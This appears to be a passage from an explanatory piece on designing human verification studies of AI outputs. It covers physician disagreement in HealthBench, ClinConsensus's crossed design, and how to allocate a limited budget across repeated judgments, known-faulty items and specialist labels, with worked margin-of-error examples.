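Using many verifiers limits the effect of a single harsh one on the average. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI health advice met particular criteria. The typical case had only two judgments, however, so there was no majority when they differed. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and on 30.0% of those about whether the AI had sought the context it needed. A benchmark of this kind can support conclusions about average scores and show which criteria need clearer wording, but it can't determine which physician was right.

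*ClinConsensus* (2026) comes closest to analysing experience strata. Two groups of physicians judged the same 23 sets of AI answers to 250 medical cases. In one group, 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, while all 45 in the other were attending physicians or more senior. Because of this crossed design, no system could score better just because more senior or more junior physicians checked it. To find out which group was more accurate, the researchers would also need cases with independently established answers.

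### What to drop when money is short

At almost no cost, researchers can hide system names, assign items at random, and record who judged what and how long it took. Known items, repeated judgments and specialists' time are expensive, and their value depends on the study's question.

A study that ranks systems can first drop most of the second and third judgments, then the known-correct items, because a low a doesn't change the order if a is the same for both systems. It should keep the crossed design and at least some known-faulty items from each system, because a difference in r between the systems can reverse the ranking.

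In the invented study, the company could drop the known-correct items and limit triple judgments to 72 real items. The same 2,160 verdicts would then cover 720 questions instead of 144. Counting only chance differences between answers, the margin of error on the raw gap between the systems would fall from about 7 points to 4. With only six verifiers, their individual reactions to each system could then be the larger source of error, so any further money should go towards more verifiers. Dropping the known-correct items is riskier when the systems write in very different styles, because verifiers may be stricter with one of them.

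A study that estimates one system's error rate can first drop the second system and the repeated judgments by ordinary verifiers, but it still needs reliable labels. Even a small random sample gives an unbiased estimate if specialists label it correctly.

Suppose the company has 100 hours and the system is right 80% of the time. Two specialists, each taking 20 minutes per answer, could label 150 answers, for a margin of about 6.4 points. They could instead label 100, leaving time for ordinary verifiers to check those 100 and another 233. Combining the labels and verdicts with PPI++ would reduce the margin to 5.7 points if the verifiers were as careful as verifier A in the first section. If their a and r were 0.90 and 0.70, the averages for system X in the invented study, the margin would be 6.9 points, worse than using all the time for specialists.

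If the company wants to know how many errors its staff will miss, known-faulty items should be among the last things it cuts, and the staff who will do the checking should judge them. Specialists can estimate how often the system is wrong, but only the staff's own verdicts on these items can show how many of those errors the staff would miss.
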